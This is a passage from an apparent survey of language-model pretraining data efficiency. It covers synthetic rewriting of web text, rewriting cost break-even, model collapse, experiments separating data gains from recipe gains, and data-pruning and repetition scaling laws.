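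DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports a much larger gain in *BeyondWeb* (2025), a project led by Maini and Vineeth Dorna. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on BeyondWeb needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the final score of the model trained on RedPajama, an open web corpus with little curation. The claim that BeyondWeb makes training 7.7 times faster comes from this comparison. But BeyondWeb starts from a selected part of DataComp-LM's corpus, so some of the gain probably comes from filtering. Training on BeyondWeb was 2.7 times faster than training on the high-quality synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, which also comes from filtered pages.

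A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of rewriting. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 45.5% after two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text. Replacing the second pass with rewrites of the same pages raised the score to 49.2%, and the full BeyondWeb recipe reached 50.4%.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, rewrote scarce factual text to get more out of it when training its Kimi K2 model. The Kimi Team explains in *Kimi K2* (2025) that a model rewrites long documents chunk by chunk, with the surrounding text as context, and a later check compares the meaning of each rewrite with its source. The team tried three ways of continuing to train an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text and tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

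| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

The first of ten rewrites accounts for 70% of the gain and takes a tenth of the compute. That may be why the Kimi Team rewrote each of its large corpora at most twice.

### Choosing a rewriter and a prompt

Small models often rewrite as well as large ones. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, usually half original and half rewritten. Training on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter gave an average score of 15.3 on 12 tests, compared with 14.8 for a 27-billion-parameter rewriter. *BeyondWeb* puts the point of diminishing returns higher, at about 3 billion parameters.

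The prompt mattered more. Turning pages into maths problems, tables, tutorials or lists of common questions gave scores of 14.3 to 15.3, compared with 13.8 for DataComp-LM's corpus and 13.1 for Wikipedia-style paraphrases. Variety also seems to help. One rewriter followed the maths prompt perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, but in a larger sample 76% of its outputs opened with the same word. Another gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its text was more varied and produced better models.

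These findings make rewriting much cheaper. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 H100 hours, or $44,000 at $3 an hour. An earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours, or just over $1 million.

The evidence on which pages to rewrite is mixed. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) reports that rewriting good Portuguese text raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor text raised it by 0.5. In *BeyondWeb*, rewrites of good pages beat rewrites of ordinary ones by only 0.6 points. Niklaus and colleagues found that replacing half of a good corpus with rewritten poor pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. In the last two experiments, the other half of the mixture was good original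 text, so the quality of the rewritten pages probably mattered less.

### When rewriting pays for itself

Writing G tokens with a model of M parameters takes about 2MG FLOP. Reading source pages of the same length takes another 2MG. Suppose a model with N parameters needs D tokens of ordinary text to reach some level of performance, and rewriting reduces this to D/m, where m is the compute multiplier before the cost of rewriting. If the developer uses the rewritten text in k training runs, it saves compute when

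k × 6N × (D − D/m) > 4MG

In the example below, D is 100 billion tokens and m is 2, so each run needs 50 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. Prices are the same as for the $250 model, and, as before, writing uses only 10% of a chip's speed. Rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $4,170, of which $3,330 is for writing. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it costs about $890.

| Model being trained | Saved per run | Runs to recover $4,170 | Runs to recover $890 |
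|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | $625 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 billion parameters | $5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion parameters | $43,750 | 1 | 1 |

These answers also hold for longer runs if m stays the same, because the saving and the cost of rewriting both grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

Maini and colleagues report that generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 chip-hours, while training a 1.3-billion-parameter model took 6,000. A threefold speed-up saves 4,000 hours per training run, so the developer would need seven runs to recover the hours spent generating the text. The researchers argue that a 13-billion-parameter model, which takes 30,000 hours to train, could recover them in one run. But a threefold speed-up would save 20,000 hours, which is not quite enough if the run needs all 85 billion tokens. It would be more than enough with a smaller rewriter that works three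 times as fast.

Counting the compute used for rewriting also reduces BeyondWeb's 7.7-fold speed-up. If an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 40% of the training tokens, rewriting would add 27% to the compute for the 8-billion-parameter training run, and the compute saving would be about 6.1-fold.

*RePro* (2025) compares rewriting with ordinary training at equal total compute. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, the baseline model trained for 115.2 billion tokens, making four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of a web pool. The run with rewritten text used the same amount of compute for rewriting and training combined, and its model did better in all five categories of tasks.

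### How much to rewrite

The most careful study of this trade-off is *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), in which Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues charge every run for its own rewriting and assume no reuse. They extend the usual scaling law to include R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E(R) + F

The floor E now depends on R, because rewrites can supply kinds of text that the original corpus lacks but can also crowd out ordinary text. F is a penalty for repeating the original text, and it is zero when there is enough original text to avoid repetition. For each compute budget, the team looked for the model size, token count and share of rewrites that gave the lowest loss.

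The first experiments used FineWeb-Edu and rewrites from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. Much of the rise is because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the trained model gets larger. Rewriting a token takes about 11 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model on it, but only about a twentieth as much as training the 22-billion-parameter model in the largest test.

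When rewrites made up 32% of its training text, that large model's loss on text from 16 sources averaged 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 without rewrites. The result was within 1.1% of the forecast. Shares of 50% and 100% gave worse results. But a third of the improvement came from a single source, a collection of programming languages, and rewriting made almost no difference on C4. Roberts and colleagues also found a smaller benefit when they started from DataComp-LM's corpus instead of FineWeb-Edu.

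### Knowledge from the rewriter

The sentence about freezing water illustrates a common objection. If rewriting works because it transfers knowledge from a stronger model, the gain is partly distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The gain would then depend on someone having already paid to train the stronger model.

Some of the gain clearly comes from what the rewriter learned in its own training. The programming result is one example, since SmolLM2's training data contained far more code than FineWeb-Edu. On the mathematics and programming tests, the best share of rewrites in the training mix eventually rose to 100%. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, 40% of the average gain on general tests came from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have corrected such misconceptions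 as it paraphrased.

Researchers often argue that a rewriter's ability hardly predicts how useful its text is. *BeyondWeb* compared four rewriters, and the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even a small published model has usually been trained on far more text (11 trillion tokens for SmolLM2) than the experimental models that learn from its rewrites.

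In a better test, Roberts and colleagues limited the original text to 5 billion tokens and, for each model they wanted to train, first trained a rewriter of the same size on that text. They used a stronger model only to produce 7 million tokens of sample rewrites, which taught the rewriter the task. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten text still beat the best result from original text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Rewriting can therefore help with very little outside knowledge, at least when the alternative is to repeat a small corpus many times. But on question answering, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with original text alone until its compute budget exceeded six passes.

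The large run also beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources, so the rewriter's ability was not a strict limit. But the run without rewrites had already beaten SmolLM2 on six of them. The accounting leaves out SmolLM2's own training, which took about 11 times as much compute as the large run.

Some developers use synthetic data partly to transfer capabilities from stronger models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, describes making new synthetic data with stronger open models as well as in-house ones.

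### Resemblance to the tests

Text rewritten as questions and answers resembles exam material, so rewriting may mainly prepare a model for the format of the tests. The gains in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments were uneven. Turning pages into tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points, while scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell below those from DataComp-LM's corpus. The SQuAD gain alone would add about 1.6 points to the 12-test average, nearly half of the 3.4-point lead that FinePhrase's table format had over that corpus.

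Format does not seem to explain all of the gains from rewriting. In *BeyondWeb*, raising the share of natural conversational text, such as question-and-answer forums, from under 4% to 50% improved scores by only 0.9 points. Models trained on rewritten text also get better at predicting ordinary text, which has no exam format, though the gain on some web sources is tiny. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the results for FinePhrase either. Niklaus and colleagues found test material in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original web text.

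### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a thousand. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes a thousand new pages, there is still a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A model trained only on pages without the fact cannot learn it, and each further round can lose more. Common phrases and typical examples gradually replace rare ones.

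*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that, under certain assumptions, even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) summarises other work showing that error can stay bounded if developers keep the real data alongside the accumulating synthetic data.

Rewriting differs from the repeated training on model output that causes the most trouble. It usually involves one round, and the rewriter works from a real page, so it can preserve a rare fact by copying it faithfully. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no decline after one round of training on rephrased text mixed with natural text, but textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns like those predicted for model collapse.

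Rewritten text works better when mixed with original text. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, training on rewritten tutorials alone gave a score of 12.3, while mixing them equally with web text gave 14.3. Maini and colleagues likewise found that models trained only on rewrites were worse at predicting many kinds of real text, which contain symbols, formatting and errors that the rewriter had removed.

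Newer web archives contain more model-written pages, which also makes it harder to be sure that the original text came from people. Rewriting those pages can amount to a second round of training on model output. To reduce this problem, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023.

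## How much of the efficiency gain came from data

Filtering, deduplicating and rewriting text reduce the compute needed to reach a given score, but developers also improved their networks and training methods over the same period. Most estimates of algorithmic progress combine the gains from both. Separating them requires training models with old recipes on new data and with new recipes on old data. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, and Jerry Han did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026.

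### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters), the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The corpora start with OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and end with Ultra-FineWeb.

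Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations once with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To see how scores change with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, repeating each run with at least three random seeds. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters and chose the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the training corpus. Every model used the same tokenizer, batch size and context length. At the prices of the $250 model, a run at the largest budget would cost about $21.

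Loss is suitable for choosing a model size within one corpus, but it cannot fairly rank models trained on different corpora, because any fixed test text favours models trained on the corpus most like it. Patel and Han therefore compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

Each multiplier compares a given budget for the older corpus or recipe with the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. The table gives the results for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the joint multiplier is calculated from its yearly rate.

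| Changed from 2019 to 2025 | FLOP needed to match 10¹⁹ FLOP of the older version | Multiplier | Rate per year | Range of the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Recipe | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes and conclude that data brought 3.24 times as much gain. Since multipliers compound, counting halvings is a fairer comparison. Better data halved the compute needed 3.6 times and better recipes halved it 1.9 times, so data contributed just under twice as much as recipes.

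The compute needed to match the original GPT-2 fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, which agrees with the joint rate. The recipe rate is close to Byrnes's independent guess, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that improvements to the core learning algorithm, not counting the transformer, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

### Why the two gains do not multiply

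The 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus needed only about 15 times less compute than the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus, whereas multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44. The product would be right if a better recipe saved the same share of compute on every corpus and at every budget. The 15-fold figure doesn't depend on this assumption because it comes from comparing the 2019 and 2025 combinations directly.

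The shortfall seems to conflict with another of Patel and Han's results. They fitted the scores of the 49 combinations with a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This explained 88% of the variance. A recipe that does well on one corpus therefore tends to do well on the others, so developers did not need a particular corpus to benefit from it.

Both results can be true because the fit adds up points at a single compute budget, while a multiplier converts points into compute, and that conversion depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new data adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If every curve rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the multipliers are 16 for data, 4 for the recipe and 63 for both, which is the product of the first two before rounding. If the curve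 for the combination rises by 7.5 points instead, its 9-point lead gives a multiplier of only 16, the same as for data alone.

A steeper curve, noise in the scores, and interactions that the sum leaves out could all contribute to the shortfall. The unexplained 12% of the variance may not be small compared with the effect of recipes. If corpora moved scores about twice as much as recipes did, as the count of halvings suggests, recipes account for only about a fifth of the variance. Some of the 12% is chance, because each of the 49 scores comes from a single run.

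Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the network alone. They replaced a small transformer's modern activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule with older versions. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 3.43-fold difference in compute, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold using fitted curves, or 2.7-fold using individual training runs. They suggest that measuring components separately exaggerates the value of each, because components developed to work together do unusually badly when one is replaced with an older version.

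Because of the shortfall, data's share of the joint gain depends on whether the data or the recipe changes first. If all three multipliers start from the same 2019 baseline, changing the data first gives a factor of 12, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a factor of 3.7, and the new data then multiplies that by about 4. Measured in halvings, data accounts for 92% of the gain in the first order and 52% in the second.

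### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han list many limits of their study. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Grok 4 is estimated to have used 50 million times as much. They expect data quality to matter less for larger models, but they also think small runs miss much of the value of better recipes. Much research on architectures and training methods has gone into making large runs possible, by preventing instability or fitting longer inputs into memory. Even at this small scale, their version of GPT-3 became unstable when trained on The Pile.

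Patel and Han looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens at every budget, including for the older recipes. Developers in 2019 lacked reliable guidance on that balance, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, so the recipe multiplier excludes the gain from correcting it. The multiplier also excludes the gain from mixture-of-experts models, because OLMo-2 is not one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gain at about a factor of two, which would raise the recipe total from 3.7 to 7.4 if it multiplied fully with the rest.

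Patel and Han acknowledge that the choice of recipe for each year matters a great deal. The contest to train a 124-million-parameter model on a fixed dataset produced a 31-fold gain in 22 months, more than eight times the gain Patel and Han found from six years of published recipes. Such tuning may not carry over to other models, but it suggests that the published recipes are well below the best a team could achieve at this size.

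OLMES may favour the newest corpora because their developers chose filters using similar multiple-choice tests. OLMES includes ARC, which accounts for two-thirds of Ultra-FineWeb's average gain over FineWeb. Patel and Han note that a benchmark of programming or problem solving would give very different multipliers and favour other kinds of curation.

Several intermediate estimates are weak. The multipliers for The Pile and for the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, come from curves extrapolated beyond the measured range. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText, an older and much smaller corpus, though Patel and Han expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. They also consider the recipe multipliers less certain than the stated ranges suggest, because results depend on the learning rate and batch size, which they could tune only to a limited extent.

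The experiment probably understates the contribution of data. Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and the experiment did not test synthetic text, newly collected sources or material written by experts. Leading developers now spend heavily on these kinds of data.

### Gundlach's account of the same progress

Gundlach and colleagues explain the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 mostly by a few changes in method. The November 2025 version of their paper accounted for a factor of 6,930, which left a factor of 3.2 unexplained. The two changes that help more at larger scale, the move to transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and data, contributed a factor of about 2,700. The revised total is 3,360, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

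This gap could include gains from better tokenizers and many small improvements that the team did not test, as well as gains from data, so it can't be treated as the contribution of data alone. It is also too uncertain to put a limit on any of these contributions. When the team varied the difference between the scaling exponents of transformers and older LSTM networks by 25% in each direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Dividing 22,000 by these totals gives a gap of anywhere from less than 1 to 45.

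Epoch AI makes the related criticism that the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. A difference in slope that holds over a small range may not hold over five more orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every network on C4, so their experiments could not measure the benefit of better training text. To estimate that benefit, they used DataComp-LM, which claims a tenfold efficiency gain for its own corpus. Most other common web corpora in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another, for runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The tenfold claim is close to Patel and Han's 12.0, while the factor of three is closer to the factor of 4 that new data adds after the recipe has improved.

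The two studies disagree less about recipes than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han's earliest recipe already used a transformer, and they rebalanced every run, so their experiment excludes the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. Both teams found that the other improvements brought modest gains at small scale. Architecture therefore gets credit for a large share of progress measured from 2012, but much less of progress measured from GPT-2.

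### Held-out loss and task scores

The two studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues, who produced the 22,000-fold estimate, use loss on standard text collections, while Patel and Han use test scores. Even with identical models, these measures could lead to different estimates of data's share of the gain.

Filtering the training data can improve a model's test scores while its loss stays the same or even rises. Ankner and colleagues saw this when they filtered The Pile. Loss averages over every token in the test text, which for ordinary web pages includes adverts, usernames and broken formatting. A filter removes much of this from the training data, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Answering a science question depends on a small part of what the model has learned, and filtering leaves more of the training budget for that part.

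A better optimizer usually lowers the loss on whatever text the developer supplies. Estimates based on loss therefore tend to capture improvements in method but miss many improvements in data. Estimates based on tests capture both, but they are also higher when the training data resembles the test. Neither way of attributing the gain is wrong, as long as it is clear whether performance means loss or test scores.

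Test scores and loss can rank recipes differently even within one experiment. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's on OLMES but had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han suspect noise in the test scores. If so, loss was the better measure of the two recipes' quality, though it could not have been used to rank the corpora.

Reinforcement learning widens the difference because, as Kaplan points out, it does not affect pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. An estimate based on pretraining loss therefore leaves out any gain from the tasks, worked solutions and practice environments that developers build for this stage.

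### The "data progress" argument

Patel and Han's experiment resembles one that the AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025). Millidge argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of the usual practice of calling everything other than compute "algorithmic". He suggests training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's data, with compute held fixed, and predicts that most of the gain would come from the data.

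The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. Beren says the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, and attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. Beren compares such gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. Llama 2 would probably still be better at tasks nobody tests, such as predicting obscure forum posts from 2008.

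This is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of data quality. A larger dataset also means more training compute for a model of the same size, and Alibaba has not released the data needed to separate the two effects. Beren acknowledges that the argument rests on experience in the field, not detailed evidence. Beren also makes exceptions, mainly for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says that changes in method may have begun to contribute more by 2025.

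*Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post sharing the essay on the forum LessWrong, at first presented Gundlach and colleagues' paper as support for the essay. Commenters objected that the paper instead shows that a few methods become more valuable as compute grows. One commenter noted that the paper explained all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold total gain without data. A naive reading is that data contributed at most threefold in 11 years. But the commenter doubted that reading, because the total was itself based on loss and might hardly reflect better data.

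Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that the team does not claim that data fills the gap, or claim to explain improvements in capability more broadly. Fogelson thinks many specific changes produced many specific improvements, and researchers have no good common unit for adding them up. The person who posted the link corrected the post and later wrote that its title was too strong, but that data still explains a significant part of progress.

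Another objection is that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave out several techniques used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists finely divided mixture-of-experts layers, a compressed form of attention, training to predict several tokens at once, and a new optimizer. Nobody else in this debate, including Patel and Han, has tested these either. The list also includes rearranging a tenth of the training text so that the model learns to fill in a missing middle, which could equally be called a change to the data. Synthetic text is just as hard to classify, because the better data comes from a better method of producing it.

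Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold estimate, considers both explanations. Ho's best guess is that all software progress, including post-training, raises efficiency tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The differences between their architectures seem far too small to explain that gain. Ho thinks that better data explains most of the remaining gain, and that methods whose benefit grows with scale are also important.

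Ho's case rests partly on distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of a larger model called BERT while using 3% as much training compute. That cuts compute more than thirtyfold for a developer who already has BERT, but a developer who had to train both models would use 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone. Ho also doubts that distillation can explain all of the efficiency gain, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

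### Models whose data are secret

Nobody outside the companies that build leading commercial models can run Patel and Han's experiment on them, because the companies publish neither their training data nor their full training recipes. There is little dispute that data contributed to the efficiency gain, but there is disagreement about how much. Byrnes writes in *Fwiw it’s unclear to me whether epoch’s methodology would make this mistake*, a comment on the debate, that everyone agrees newer models are much better than older ones trained with the same compute, partly because of data and partly because of other advances.

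Spending on data is indirect evidence of its value. Beren put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Companies probably wouldn't spend this much if they expected no benefit. But their spending reflects the benefit they expect from buying more data, so it doesn't show what share of past efficiency gains came from data. Better web filtering, for example, may have saved a lot of compute at very little cost.

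Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before the article, although training compute grew little. Methods that become more valuable with scale would need growing training runs to produce such gains, so Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause. New methods that work equally well at any scale, or heavier use of reinforcement learning, could also explain the gains.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates from 13 models that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, compared with about 0.022 a year before. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, so adding more or better code to the training data would lower it. The acceleration could therefore come partly from better data, but this result doesn't show how much.

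Even when a company lets outsiders examine its evidence, that evidence may not become public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. Details of how a company builds its training data would presumably count as such information.

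Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish data on it. A company that compares each new method with the one it replaces, at its current scale, avoids attributing new gains to old inventions such as the transformer. It could measure the gain from better data in the same way, by training its current recipe on both last year's corpus and the current one.

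The largest developers could afford to test each of two recipes on each of two corpora, which takes four runs. At 10²² FLOP each, a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget, the four runs would cost about $83,000 at the prices paid for the $250 model. Tuning and repeated runs would multiply that several times, but the total would still be tiny compared with the billions of dollars these developers spend on research compute each year.

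## Why curation gains persist or fade as training grows

Even a four-run comparison at 10²² FLOP would not show whether better data saves the same share of compute in a run a thousand times larger. Patel and Han's multiplier of 12 comes from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, in which the models probably never saw the same page twice. A larger run can use up a strictly filtered corpus. A larger model may also learn from text that would only have hurt a smaller one's performance. Both effects would shrink the multiplier, but one well-known theory predicts that selection helps more as datasets grow.

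### The argument that selection can beat a power law

Under a power law, each doubling of the dataset cuts the error by the same fraction, so each successive cut takes more new data than the last. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) reports that cutting the error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, and argues that most of the extra examples are redundant. A developer who could pick out the useful ones might make the error fall exponentially, by the same fraction each time a set number of examples is added.

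They derived this from a student–teacher model, in which one very simple network learns to imitate another. Both are perceptrons. A perceptron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the sum is positive. The teacher's weights T are fixed, and they determine the label of each random input x:

y = sign(T · x)

The student sees only the inputs and labels. When T · x is close to zero, the input lies near the boundary between yes and no, and a student with slightly wrong weights will get it wrong. Such examples are hard, and those far from the boundary are easy. The selection procedure has four steps:

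1. Train a probe student briefly on the whole pool.
2. Compute each example's margin, y(J · x), where J is the probe's weights.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those examples alone.

With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. When the pool is large, keeping the hard examples, which lie close to the boundary, lowers the error because the student can easily learn the boundary's rough position and the hard examples help refine it. When the pool is small, keeping the hard examples does worse than choosing at random, and keeping the easy ones works best. A student with little data has not yet learned the boundary's rough position, and the hard examples reveal little about it.

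If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the 1 ÷ P law, though at a lower level. For the exponential fall to continue, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction each time the pool grows. The ranking must also be almost perfect. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

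### How the theory fared on images

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary image classifiers on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet. On all three, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger datasets more strictly. On CIFAR-10, the best strategy switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the dataset grew, as the theory predicts. On SVHN, ranking examples with a probe trained for 4 passes led back to a power law, as predicted for a poor ranking, while using a probe trained for 40 passes did not.

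The practical saving on ImageNet was modest. Most published scores for ranking examples worked poorly there, and the best let the team discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. With the same number of passes, that is a compute multiplier of 1.25, not counting the compute used for scoring. The team's own score, the distance between an image's embedding and the nearest cluster centre, needed little compute and did about as well as the best compute-intensive score. Savings were larger in fine-tuning, where a model already trained on a bigger image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10.

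*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores cannot beat the power law because it generally works badly when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less. The exponential curve depends on such strict pruning.

Web filters routinely keep far less than 30% of the data and still help, mostly by removing bad examples. Pruning ImageNet instead means choosing among good examples, because its makers had already removed most uninformative pictures. The experiments on clean image sets are therefore weak evidence of how long a web filter's benefit lasts.

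### What a repeated token is worth

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long enough run has to make several passes over it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these extra passes by training more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. The largest model's final loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. The team also found no significant difference on 19 language tasks between models trained with one pass and models trained with up to four.

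A 0.5% difference is small but not negligible. Under the corrected scaling law, training a model of that size on 16% fewer fresh tokens would make it worse by about the same amount.

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated ones:

D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/r))

U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of passes, and the constant r, which they estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

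| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 40 billion | 37 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 160 billion | 105 billion | 66% |
| 40 | 400 billion | 149 billion | 37% |
| 100 | 1 trillion | 160 billion | 16% |

This corpus is worth at most 160 billion fresh tokens, however long the training run. Even with that limit, the formula overestimates the corpus's value at the bottom of the table, because it doesn't account for the harm extra passes can do. In the team's experiments, models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training.

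Later work suggests that repeated text loses its value sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten with 300. The older formula predicts that this takes about 25 passes. Part of the difference may arise because Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, a common setting that keeps parameters small and makes repetition less harmful.

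They also found a simple rule for the cost of repetition, measured as the extra loss compared with fresh text:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (k − 1) × N ÷ U

The loss here is in bits per byte, and N is the number of parameters. At a fixed training budget, a filter that keeps half as much text doubles the number of passes and halves the amount of unique text, U, so the extra loss rises more than fourfold. A small corpus also limits larger models more. On the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. On web text, the best number of passes hardly changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model.

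Repeating each part of the corpus many times in a row was far worse than going through the whole corpus repeatedly. Results also worsened after fewer repetitions with code than with prose.

### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that filtering image-caption data can improve results in a short training run but worsen them in a long one. They started from a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs and applied LAION's filtering rule, which kept about a tenth. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks than the model trained on the whole pool. Its lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million pairs the model trained on the whole pool was better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had used each of its pairs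 about 35 times.

To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues divided the pool into groups by quality and gave each group its own scaling law:

error = a × n^b + d

where n is the number of pairs seen and b is negative. A more negative b means that the error falls faster. It was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. They assumed that b shrinks towards zero each time the model sees the same pairs again, halving after a fixed number of repeats. After four passes, fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth were already more useful than another pass over the best.

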